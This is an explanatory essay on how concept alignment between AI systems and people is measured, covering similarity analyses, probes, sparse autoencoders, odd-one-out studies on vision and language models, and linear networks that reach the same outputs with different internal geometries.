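# What concept-alignment measures reveal about the internal representations of AI systems

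## Concepts, behaviour and internal representations

Concept alignment is the degree to which an AI system's concepts match people's in what they cover, how they relate to one another, and how they are used. Researchers usually test it by giving people and a model the same task, such as rating how alike two animals are, and measuring how closely their answers agree. These tests come from cognitive science, which cannot observe people's concepts directly and infers them from behaviour. Researchers with access to a neural network can also read its activations, the numbers its units take on as it processes an input. An internal representation is the pattern of activations that stands for an input or some property of it. By examining these patterns, researchers can check whether a network that answers like a person has any person-like internal representations.

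In this work, a concept includes more than a label. Someone who has the concept *bird* can tell birds from other things, even in difficult cases. They judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin, an effect psychologists call typicality. They know how birds relate to other things (a bird is an animal, and is more like a bat than a chair). They can also use the concept, for example to count the birds in a photograph or to guess that an unfamiliar bird lays eggs. A system can match people on only some of these abilities.

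Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, often use a looser notion of a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. By this definition, a network may have concepts that no human language names. Tests of concept alignment cannot find these because the tests start from concepts people already have.

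Two parties can use the same word without sharing a concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. It also borrows an argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. The paper concludes that claims of mutual understanding should rest on shared conceptual structure rather than fluent conversation. Taken strictly, Quine's argument threatens every test based on behaviour, including the ones people run on each other. Such tests can still catch errors like the classifier's, which a few photographs of wolves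 on grass would have exposed, but their success depends heavily on which cases the tester thinks to try.

### Why values depend on concepts

Most discussion of AI alignment concerns values. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that concepts must be aligned first, because what a person values depends on the concepts they use to understand the situation. Their opening example is someone standing in a bike lane. If she does not know what the lane is for, an observer who assumes she does will conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

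Rane and colleagues make the argument precise with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. Given a person's observed path ζ through an environment, a program computes P(R | ζ), the probability of a reward function R. It scores each candidate R by how likely a near-optimal planner with those rewards would be to take that path. This calculation assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of how the environment works, written T. Rane and colleagues instead allow the person to plan with a simplified picture T̃, called a construal, and infer the rewards and construal together by computing P(R, T̃ | ζ).

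In their example, Alice prefers the coffee at a bakery to the coffee at a fast-food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can be reached only through an unlocked building. Alice does not know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. A program that assumes she knows the whole map infers that she prefers fast food.

A simulation of this used grid mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal, where some blocks contain passable squares called notches. The simulated demonstrators did or did not understand notches and preferred one goal or the other, and each was shown on three grids. In the hard case, the demonstrator prefers pink, does not understand notches, and reaches pink on only one of the three grids. The program that inferred only rewards confidently inferred that yellow was worth more, while the program that also inferred the construal correctly inferred that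 pink was.

Rane and colleagues give an upper bound on the performance lost because of this error. The bound is proportional to the largest reward, to the mismatch between T and T̃, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ sets how much future rewards count. The last factor is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. Because this is an upper bound, it shows that a small conceptual mismatch can greatly reduce performance, but not that it usually does.

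They then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hard case 70 of them inferred the right preference, against 98 or 99 in the other three. Across the four cases, people's judgments correlated at 0.970 with the program that modelled construals and at 0.757 with the one that did not, though four data points are very few for a correlation. Participants read in the instructions that notches are hard to see and that some walkers might not be paying attention to them, so the study shows that people can reason about someone else's construal when prompted, but is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

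The argument also differs from its usual slogan. The successful program does not share the demonstrator's concepts. It represents notches correctly, and it succeeds because it also models someone who doesn't. The result supports the claim that a machine must represent people's concepts accurately to infer their values, but it does not show that the machine must use those concepts in its own reasoning. Alice could also be described as having a false belief about a door rather than an unusual concept, though the formal point holds under either description. The paper acknowledges that the possible construals were hard-coded, which would be unworkable in most real settings.

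Even the weaker claim, that a system must grasp human concepts in order to grasp human values, gives a reason to measure how well it grasps those concepts.

### Measures of behaviour, and measures that only look like them

A behavioural measure uses nothing but a system's outputs, such as its answers, ratings or choices. The main kinds are these:

- In similarity ratings, a person or model gives a number for how alike two things are, one pair at a time.
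- In odd-one-out tasks, they see three items and pick the one that fits least, which implies that the other two form the closest pair. The best-known large collection uses THINGS, a set of everyday object concepts with images.
- Typicality ratings ask how good an example of its category an item is.
- Sorting tasks ask for groups, either freely or in a fixed number.
- Tests of definition and use ask for an account of the concept, then check whether the person or model can recognise new cases of it and do something with it.

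People disagree with one another on all of these, which limits the score any model can reach. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. If 80 of 100 people, shown a robin, a penguin and a bat, pick the bat as the odd one out and 20 pick the penguin, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most 80 per cent of their choices. A score of 75 per cent is very good if the ceiling is 80 per cent, but less good if it is 98 per cent.

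An embedding-based measure uses different evidence about the model, though it looks similar on the page. Researchers take internal vectors, which are lists of numbers that the network computes for each item, and calculate how close they are, often using the cosine of the angle between them. This doesn't involve asking the model any questions. The human data still come from behaviour.

Papers often report measures of behaviour and of internal representations under one name. In *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts*, Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) took 43 psychological questionnaires whose items experts had already divided into categories. They asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of every pair of items within a questionnaire. For BERT, an older language model, and for an OpenAI embedding model, they computed cosines between the items' vectors.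 They then clustered the items and checked the clusters against the experts' categories. The best GPT-4 version reached about 66 per cent accuracy, the embedding model about 64, and BERT 48, against 32 for chance. They treat all these results as concept alignment and conclude that language models "internalize psychological categories".

For GPT-4, the evidence does not establish that conclusion, because it consists of numbers the model produced in reply to a prompt. Reversing the order of the items changed GPT-4's accuracy significantly on two of the eight questionnaires tested this way. A stable internal map of the concepts would not by itself give a reason to expect that change. The cosines are calculated from vectors inside a network, but they don't show how the network uses those vectors.

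Other papers also use these terms inconsistently. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree, and lists "concept(ual) alignment" among its many other names. *TUX* (2026) uses "representational alignment" for a behavioural measure, based on a game in which people and language models place cues along a spectrum. In *Alignment Games* (2026), conceptual alignment is the process by which a person and an AI system reach a good enough shared interpretation of a task while working on it. An alignment score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it was computed from.

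### Similarity matrices and a worked case

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems whose internal representations have no obvious common measure. For each system, researchers build a similarity matrix, a table of how similar every pair of items is, and then correlate the two tables. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that the tables can come from behaviour, brain data or a network's activations. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe one of the earliest applications, which compared monkeys with people. The monkeys' data came from electrodes and the people's from brain scans, so the recordings could not be compared directly. Because both groups had seen the same pictures, each group's data gave a table over the same pairs, and the two tables agreed.

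RSA is a behavioural measure if the model's table comes from its ratings, and an embedding-based one if the table comes from vectors. Either way, it reduces many comparisons to one number, which can lose information, as a small example shows. A robin, a penguin, a bat and a chair form six pairs, which people rank from most to least similar. Model A swaps the first two pairs in this ranking, and Model B swaps the last two.

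| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin–penguin | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| robin–bat | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| penguin–bat | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| bat–chair | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| penguin–chair | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| robin–chair | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for each pair and n is the number of pairs. For both models, two of the six pairs differ by one rank, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.943.

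Both models get this high score, but Model A's error is more serious. Model B disagrees with people about whether a penguin or a robin is less like a chair, which hardly matters. Model A treats the robin as more similar to the bat than to the penguin, which splits the category *bird*. An odd-one-out test distinguishes the two models. Model B agrees with people on all four possible trios, while Model A agrees on only three because it picks the penguin out of robin, penguin and bat. With a thousand items there are 499,500 pairs, so a network could get a whole category wrong without changing the correlation much.

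### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

It would be natural to conclude that Model A lacks the concept *bird*. That does not follow. Suppose it represents each item by three numbers:

- robin (2, 1, 3)
- penguin (0, 1, 3)
- bat (2, 0, 3)
- chair (0, −2, 0)

The straight-line distances between these points give Model A's ranking, with the robin closest to the bat. Yet the second number is 1 for both birds and zero or below for everything else, so the points do contain information about which items are birds, but it has little effect on the distances.

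A probe is a tool for finding such information. It is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. The usual linear version computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the vector of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the probe's estimate that the property is present. In the toy case, weights of (0, 1, 0) and a constant of −0.5 give a positive sum for the robin and the penguin and a negative one for the bat and the chair, so the probe classifies all four correctly. (Four points are far too few to prove anything, since a linear classifier can separate these four under any labelling whatever. Real probes have to work on items they were not trained on.)

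Multiplying the second number in every vector by three makes the distances reproduce the human ranking perfectly and raises the correlation from 0.943 to 1, although it adds no information to the vectors. Similarly, Muttenthaler and colleagues report that most of the computer vision models in an earlier study agreed poorly with people when used unmodified, and that a learned linear transformation of their vectors could reduce the gap. A model can therefore score low on an embedding-based measure even when its vectors contain the information needed to match human judgements.

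To train a probe, researchers must already know which property they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active units out of many, in the hope that each unit has one meaning. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer vector z, and a decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

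averaged over many activations. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Each entry of z is a latent. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common.

The extracted features may not be the model's own concepts. Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may have no causal role or may be illusory. They also describe a failure called absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. For example, a latent that seems to mean *bird* might stay inactive for penguins because a separate penguin latent activates instead. Anyone interpreting the latents could mistake this for a fact about how the network represents penguins.

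Probes and latents show what information can be read out of a network, but the network may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers use interventions, in which they change an internal activation and observe whether the output changes. Ablation overwrites part of the activation with a neutral value, while steering adds a direction to it, so that h becomes h + αv for a chosen direction v and strength α. In the toy network, one could set the second number to zero for every item. If the later layers don't use that number, every answer will stay the same, showing that the network carries information about birds that it never uses.

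In one of the survey's examples, researchers studied refusal in language models. They subtracted a model's average activations on requests it complies with from its average activations on requests it refuses, and found that intervening along the resulting direction strongly changed how readily the model refused. Barez and colleagues caution that although a successful intervention shows causal influence, the same direction may affect several things at once, and the network may represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

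### Four questions

These kinds of evidence bear on different questions about a model and a concept, and much confusion comes from mistaking an answer to one question for an answer to another.

- Does the model answer as people do? Behavioural measures address this.
- Is the information present inside? Probes address this most directly. Sparse autoencoders can help, and embedding-based measures bear on it only in part, because they also depend on how heavily the network weights the information.
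- Does the network use the information? This takes an intervention.
- Can a person understand what is inside? This takes a study with people.

A network cannot use information it does not have, so a clean intervention showing that it uses some information also shows that the information is present. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that if two systems behave differently, either their representations differ or the step from representation to output does. But two networks can give identical answers from very different representations, just as quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by quite different steps. Even when representations match, a model may not use the concepts in the way that people do, which is why Rane and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, call such correspondences only clues.

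Feature interpretability is how well people can say what an internal feature responds to, or predict where it will respond. It is the easiest property to leave untested, because a researcher who has found a tidy-looking latent already feels that they understand it. Barez and colleagues propose a related test for explanations of a model, in which people see an explanation and then predict what the model will do on new inputs. The explanation's score is their accuracy minus the accuracy of people who had no explanation. If 60 per cent predict correctly without the explanation and 62 per cent with it, it has added two percentage points, however convincing it looked. A network could use the relevant information to answer just as people do, and explanations of it could still score no higher than this.

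## Odd-one-out choices and the dimensions behind them

A single odd-one-out choice carries little information. Someone who sees a tomato, a lipstick and a rock might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* to explain why they collect a very large number of choices. If each object appears with many different objects, the choices together show which of its properties matter to people.

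### The THINGS task

The task uses 1,854 everyday objects. An online worker sees photographs of three of them, without names, and picks the odd one out. Random guessing matches a person's choice one time in three. The public dataset now holds 4.7 million judgements, which cover fewer than one in 200 of the about 1.06 billion possible trios.

To estimate the noise ceiling, Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 trios. After they removed careless workers, 614 trios still had at least 20 answers. The ceiling, the average share of answers that matched the most common choice, was 67.3 per cent (later papers give 67.2). A model that scores 50 per cent is therefore about halfway from chance to the best possible score.

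### From choices to dimensions

Zheng and colleagues assume that a list of numbers, one for each of several dimensions, describes every object. The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product of their lists:

S_ij = Σ_f x_if x_jf

Here x_if is the weight of object i on dimension f. Two objects are similar if they both have large weights on the same dimensions. When a person sees i, j and k, the probability that they judge i and j the most similar pair is

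P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

This formula, called a softmax, turns the three similarities into probabilities that add up to one and gives most of the probability to the largest similarity. The model treats inconsistency in one person's choices and disagreement between people as the same kind of randomness.

Nobody tells the model what the dimensions are. A program starts with random weights and adjusts them to minimise

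−Σ log P(chosen pair) + λ Σ x_if, with every x_if ≥ 0

The first sum runs over all the trios in the data and is large when the model gives low probability to the pairs people chose. The second is a penalty, like the one used to train a sparse autoencoder, that makes the dimensions sparse, so each object has only a few. Because weights cannot be negative, a dimension can only add to similarity. Otherwise, a chair and a spoon could become more similar because both had negative weights on *animal*.

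Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions. The penalty shrank many to almost nothing, leaving 49, and the median object used 14 of these. Some dimensions concerned kinds of thing, and others concerned function or appearance. The model predicted 63.7 per cent of choices on new trios, close to the ceiling. The best vectors derived from text predicted only 49.3 per cent, although they sorted the objects into 23 categories just as well as the 49 dimensions did.

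A later method, *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022), uses the same choice model but makes the weights sparse in a different way. It models each weight as coming either from a narrow spike around zero or from a broad spread of larger values, and it estimates how uncertain each weight is. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have weights on it that are confidently above zero, whereas the earlier method used a hand-picked cut-off.

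### What the choices leave open

The choices alone are not enough to show that the fitted dimensions are the properties people have in mind. Suppose there are two dimensions, *bird* and *flies*, and three animals. The last column of the table shows each animal's vector after a rotation of about 37 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (0.8x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.8y).

| | Original (*bird*, *flies*) | Rotated |
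|---|---|---|
| robin | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| penguin | (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| bat | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

In the original version, the dot product is 4 for robin and penguin, 1 for robin and bat, and 0 for penguin and bat. The rotated vectors give the same three values; for robin and penguin, 1 × 1.6 + 2 × 1.2 is again 4. Both versions therefore predict that people will pick the bat as the odd one out 94 per cent of the time. This holds for any rotation R, in any number of dimensions, because (Rx)·(Ry) = x·y. More data would not help to choose between the versions, since they give the same predictions for every possible trio. But the new axes no longer correspond to *bird* and *flies*. The second axis mixes the two properties, and its value is highest for the robin and lowest for the bat.

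The fitting doesn't allow negative weights, which excludes the rotated version because it gives the bat one. If the data had covered only the robin and the penguin, both versions would have been allowed, but the sparsity penalty would have favored the original, because its weights add up to 5, compared with 5.8 after rotation.

Repeated fits with these constraints produce similar dimensions. Zheng and colleagues fitted their model 11 more times from different random starts and got between 47 and 50 dimensions each time. On average, about 39 dimensions in one fit had a counterpart in another that correlated at 0.8 or more. This is good evidence that the dimensions are stable, but not that the constraints are right, because every run used the same ones. The number of dimensions also depends on the data and the method. Later fits to the 4.7 million human judgements gave 66 dimensions with the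 older method and 68 with VICE. The claim that people treat red things as similar therefore has firmer support than the claim that the mind has a separate dimension for redness.

### How vision models score

In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) scored a wide range of vision models on the task. They took each model's embeddings (its internal vectors) for the three images, found the pair with the highest cosine similarity, and counted the third image as the model's choice.

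A model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, correlated only weakly (0.099) with its agreement with people. Using larger models or different architectures did not consistently improve agreement. The training data and objective mattered much more.

The researchers then learned a linear transformation for each model, a matrix W, and multiplied every vector by W before computing the similarities. They fitted W to human choices about some objects and tested it on others. This raised agreement substantially, and it also helped on two separate datasets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. On the odd-one-out task, the best models reached 60 to 61.5 per cent agreement, against about 64 for VICE, which learns directly from human choices about the same images. The best models scored about the same although their training sets ranged from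 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data would close the gap.

The rotation example helps to explain what W does. A pure rotation would leave every dot product alone, so any gain must come from stretching some directions and shrinking others, as when tripling one number brought Model A into line with people. Because W comes from human judgements, the improved score describes what someone can extract from the model with human help. (*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* fits a similar map, and researchers also train models on such judgements.)

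The team also used the VICE dimensions to sort trios by the property that made two of the objects similar. Models did well on food and animals but poorly on sports equipment and royal objects. This weakness was most visible in models trained only on ImageNet.

### Human and network dimensions compared

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the properties behind a network's agreement with people. They treated the network like a participant in the odd-one-out experiment and used VICE to fit one set of dimensions to its choices and another to people's.

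Their main network was VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They fed it 24,102 photographs, 13 for each THINGS object, and recorded the activations of the 4,096 units in the layer just before the output. They then drew 20 million random trios and took the pair with the largest dot product as the network's choice. For the human data, they used the 4.7 million public judgements. Using VICE, they found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The network's dimensions captured 84 per cent of the variance in its similarities, while the human dimensions captured 83 per cent, or 91 per cent of the variance that could be explained given the noise in the data.

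Two experts from the laboratory rated every dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed 82 per cent of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. Typical semantic dimensions concerned food or technology, while visual ones concerned properties such as round, green or stringy. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, with few mixed ones, while VGG-16's were mostly visual or mixed. VGG-16's dimensions were also somewhat harder to interpret. According to the preprint of the same title (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024), uninterpretable dimensions accounted for 8.0 per cent of the variance in the network's fitted dimensions and 3.8 per cent in people's.

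The researchers checked several ways in which this result might have misled them:

- VGG-16 might be unusual, but four other networks leaned the same way. One of them was CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and showed a smaller visual bias than the rest.
- Within VGG-16 the bias was strongest in the early layers, so the choice of a late layer did not create it.
- The raters might have been biased. The team therefore tried to predict each dimension from vectors that a program had learned from text alone, reasoning that semantic dimensions should be easier to predict. This separated the raters' visual and semantic labels with up to 90 per cent accuracy for the human dimensions.
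- Instructions to focus on the object might have pushed people towards meaning. In a test on 300 trios, people told to look at the whole image chose in much the same way.

These checks make the difference hard to dismiss, though they all use axes that VICE selected. Applying the same method to people and networks makes the comparison fair, but sparse, non-negative axes may not suit both equally well.

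The study also tested how far the names people had given the dimensions could be trusted. The team built a linear map from VGG-16's activations to the 70 dimensions so that they could calculate a dimension's value for any new image. They used heat maps to find the parts of a photograph that drove a dimension, generated artificial images to push its value as high as possible, and edited real photographs, for instance by turning a white toilet black. The results largely fitted the names. Taken alone, they would suggest that the network had many human-like concepts.

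The network's dimensions looked less human-like when compared directly with the human ones. The human and network similarity matrices correlated moderately (0.55, using RSA), and the best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. But when the researchers looked for images on which a matched pair disagreed, they found that the network's *animal* dimension was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. Its *string* dimension included things that were nothing like string. Finding these errors required a second set of judgements about the same images. The usual interpretability tools had missed them because they mostly show where a dimension is high, and the top-scoring images on the *animal* dimension were animals.

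Mahner and colleagues also tested which dimensions mattered to individual choices by removing one dimension at a time, for a sample of 10 million trios, and recording how much the predicted probability of the choice changed. The human choices depended mainly on semantic dimensions, even more than the number of those dimensions would suggest, while the network's choices depended more on visual and mixed ones. In a sizeable share of trios, people and the network picked the same object for different reasons. Animals, for example, tend to look alike and are also the same kind of thing, so either property can lead to the same answer.

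This removal test changes the fitted dimensions and leaves the network's activations unchanged. It shows which dimensions best explain the choices that the researchers computed from VGG-16's vectors, but not whether VGG-16 uses those dimensions to classify photographs. Testing that would require intervening on the activations. Similarly, Mahner and colleagues point out that people may also rely on mainly visual information when they recognise an object at a glance, and that their similarity judgements might not show it.

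A broader survey supports the same conclusion. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* decomposed the vectors of 162 vision models and found that some dimensions recur in many models while others are specific to one. The model-specific dimensions were more closely related to low-level visual properties. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices with 42 per cent accuracy, and the other half with 37 per cent. Both figures are nearer to chance than to the ceiling, so even the shared dimensions, used as they are, predict human choices poorly.

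### Language models: answers, activations and brains

Researchers can also give this test to language models. Du, Fu and colleagues gave the trios from the human dataset to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). Gemini, which accepts images, received the photographs, while ChatGPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short description from sources such as Wikipedia. The researchers then used Zheng and colleagues' method to fit 66 dimensions to each model's answers, to match the number that an earlier study had found for people.

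| | People | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own new choices predicted by the dimensions | 64.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| Ceiling for that prediction | 67.2% | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 87.1% | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Dimensions easy to interpret, out of 66 | 62 | 60 | 57 |
| Dimensions matching a human one (r > 0.4) | – | 31 | 42 |

All the figures in this table come from people's and models' answers. The first row shows how well each set of dimensions predicts the choices of the people or model it was derived from, so Gemini's 63.4 per cent is not its rate of agreement with people. The ceiling for people reflects disagreement between individuals, whereas a model's ceiling reflects how consistently it answers a repeated question. ChatGPT-3.5's ceiling was only 65.1 per cent, even though the researchers had set its randomness close to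 zero.

The matches in the last row are loose, since at a correlation of 0.4, one dimension accounts for 16 per cent of the variance in the other. Still, all three sources had dimensions for animals, food and electronics. The models split some categories more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables or livestock, while people had dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had. The absence of colour dimensions is weak evidence that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks colour concepts, because it never saw the colours in the photographs. It is more informative for Gemini, which did see them.

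Neither company gives outsiders access to these models' activations, so Du and colleagues tested the link between answers and internal vectors on two smaller open models. For each model, they built two similarity matrices for 48 objects, one from its answers and one from the cosines between its vectors. The two matrices correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1, which handles text, and at 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also handles images. Qwen2-VL's answers correlated with human similarities at 0.70, but its vectors correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.49.

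Du and colleagues read this as support for using answers to study models whose internals are inaccessible. There is also reason for caution, because answers that agree with a model's own vectors at 0.38 are a poor guide to those particular vectors. The Qwen2-VL vectors came from the part of the model that processes images before the language model does, so the human-like structure may arise later. A comparison across all the layers might find one where vectors and answers agree closely, but comparing one layer per model cannot show whether such a layer exists.

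Du and colleagues also tested how well each set of dimensions accounted for patterns of brain activity, using scans of four people looking at photographs of natural scenes. Gemini's dimensions did well in regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places. In an analysis based on RSA, they performed about 85 per cent as well as the human dimensions, and ChatGPT-3.5's about 60 per cent as well. In another analysis, which predicted activity at individual points in the brain, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions reached 90 per cent and Gemini's nearly equalled the human ones.

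The study compares human brain activity with dimensions fitted to the models' answers. These dimensions also help to predict the brain activity, which is striking for models that have since been overtaken several times. The study does not locate the dimensions in either model's activations, so the "representations" in the paper's title are, for ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini, inferred from behaviour.

### Breaking one score into concepts

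Mahner and colleagues began with a single number, 0.55, and learned most by breaking it into its components. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method for doing this with pairs of networks. The method treats a concept as a region of activation space, possibly curved, where many vectors lie close together, rather than assuming that it corresponds to an axis or any other straight direction.

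To find such regions, they record a network's activations for small parts of many images, compress them to fewer dimensions, and search for dense clusters. Each cluster counts as a concept. Every image part gets a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to each concept. Two networks are aligned to the extent that pairs of image parts that belong together in one also belong together in the other.

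When every item belongs to exactly one cluster, the overall score is the share of pairs that both networks treat alike, which statisticians call the Rand index. Suppose network P groups the robin with the penguin and leaves the bat and the chair on their own, while network Q puts all three animals together and leaves out the chair. They agree on four of the six pairs, so their alignment is 0.67. To compare a single concept α in P with a concept β in Q, Vielhaben and colleagues average the following quantity over all pairs of items i and j:

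| |P^α(i) − P^α(j)| − |Q^β(i) − Q^β(j)| |

P^α(i) is the degree to which item i belongs to concept α. In the example, the distance between the two *chair* concepts is 0, because both networks separate the chair from everything else. The distance between P's *bird* and Q's *animal* is 0.5. The overall 0.67 gave no hint that the whole disagreement was about the bat. (The separate distances do not add up to the overall one. Their sum only sets an upper limit on it.)

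Rotating a network's vectors does not change the distances between them, so clusters based on those distances do not depend on the choice of axes. Other choices still affect the clusters, such as how to compress the vectors and the minimum cluster size, and compression distorts the original density to some extent.

Vielhaben and colleagues applied the method to four vision transformers, a common type of image network, with the same architecture but different training. One had learned from labelled images, one from images with captions, and two from images alone. The more supervision a network had received, the less semantic structure its representations showed. A classifier may need only to keep its classes apart, without placing related classes near each other, so training on labels may not teach a network how people relate those categories.

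This analysis used no human data, so its concepts are clusters that may not match anything people would name. Extending it to people would require human membership scores for the same images. One possible source is the set of weights derived for each object from the THINGS odd-one-out choices.

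## Networks with the same outputs and different internal representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that networks can perform the same task with different internal geometries. They studied a network simple enough to solve exactly, and worked out which of its internal properties the task determines and which it leaves open. Because the geometry can vary, an embedding-based score, such as VGG-16's correlation of 0.55 with people, may not be good evidence about how the task gets done.

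### The same function from different weights

The network has two layers and no nonlinear steps. It turns an input x into hidden activations W₁x and multiplies those by W₂, so its output is

W₂W₁x

Now take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, which equals the old output for every possible input. The hidden similarity matrix, which holds the dot product of the hidden activations for each pair of inputs, changes from

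XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X

where the columns of X are the inputs. If Q is a rotation, QᵀQ is the identity matrix and nothing changes, which is also why rotating the odd-one-out dimensions left every predicted choice alone. Any other Q can stretch some directions and shrink others.

Suppose the first input number records whether an animal is a bird and the second whether it flies. In a balanced network, W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix. In a lopsided one, W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10), so the first layer multiplies the two numbers by 10 and 0.1, and the second layer undoes that scaling.

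| | Input | Hidden, balanced | Hidden, lopsided | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| penguin | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| bat | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 1) |

In the balanced network's hidden layer, the robin has a cosine of 0.71 with both the penguin and the bat. In the lopsided network, the cosines are almost 1 and 0.01. Someone who looked only at the lopsided network's vectors would conclude that it barely distinguishes robins from penguins and represents robins and bats as almost unrelated. Swapping the 10 and the 0.1 in both matrices would reverse the two cosines and lead to the opposite conclusion. No test of outputs could distinguish these networks, and a linear probe could read both properties perfectly from any of them, but an embedding-based measure could still give them different scores for agreement with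 people.

Networks can also have the same hidden similarities but different outputs. For example, changing the balanced network's W₂ to diag(1, −1) while keeping its first layer would change its outputs but not its hidden similarities.

The linear transformations that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to vision models can undo this kind of change, because the possible transformations include Q⁻¹.

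### Four classes of solution

Many pairs of weight matrices reach the lowest possible error on the training data. Braun and colleagues sort them into four overlapping classes by what else they minimise. In the table, ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M.

| Class of solution | Also minimises | Unique similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | no |
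| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |

The least-squares condition restricts only the product W₂W₁. Q cancels out of that product, so the hidden layer can vary almost freely. Braun and colleagues took a task with 16 items in a tree of categories, in which a pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. They found weights that solved the task while the hidden activations for the 16 items formed the shape of an elephant. The similarity matrix of these activations had a lot of structure, but none of it reflected the categories.

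The two minimum-norm classes penalize each layer separately, which removes most of this freedom. Suppose a single path through the network, with one weight w₁ into a hidden unit and one weight w₂ out of it, has to multiply its input by a positive number s. Any pair with w₂w₁ = s does this, but w₁² + w₂² reaches its minimum, 2s, only when both weights are √s or both are −√s. Minimizing this sum therefore makes both layers scale their input by the same factor.

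Larger networks follow the same rule. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits the least-squares map into independent paths, USVᵀ. The diagonal matrix S holds the strength of each path, and the columns of V are the input directions to which the paths respond. The minimum weight-norm solutions are

W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ

where R is any matrix for which RᵀR is the identity. Because R is free, individual hidden units can look quite different from one solution to the next. In the similarity matrix R cancels, leaving XᵀVSVᵀX, and the training data determine everything in that expression. A similar calculation for the minimum representation-norm class, which puts the cost on the hidden activations and the second layer, gives a matrix that is also unique but usually different.

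In the category task, items closer together in the tree were more similar in the minimum representation-norm matrix. The minimum weight-norm matrix reflected both the tree and accidental similarities between the random input vectors. So a network's similarity matrix can be unique and still only partly reflect the categories the network has learned.

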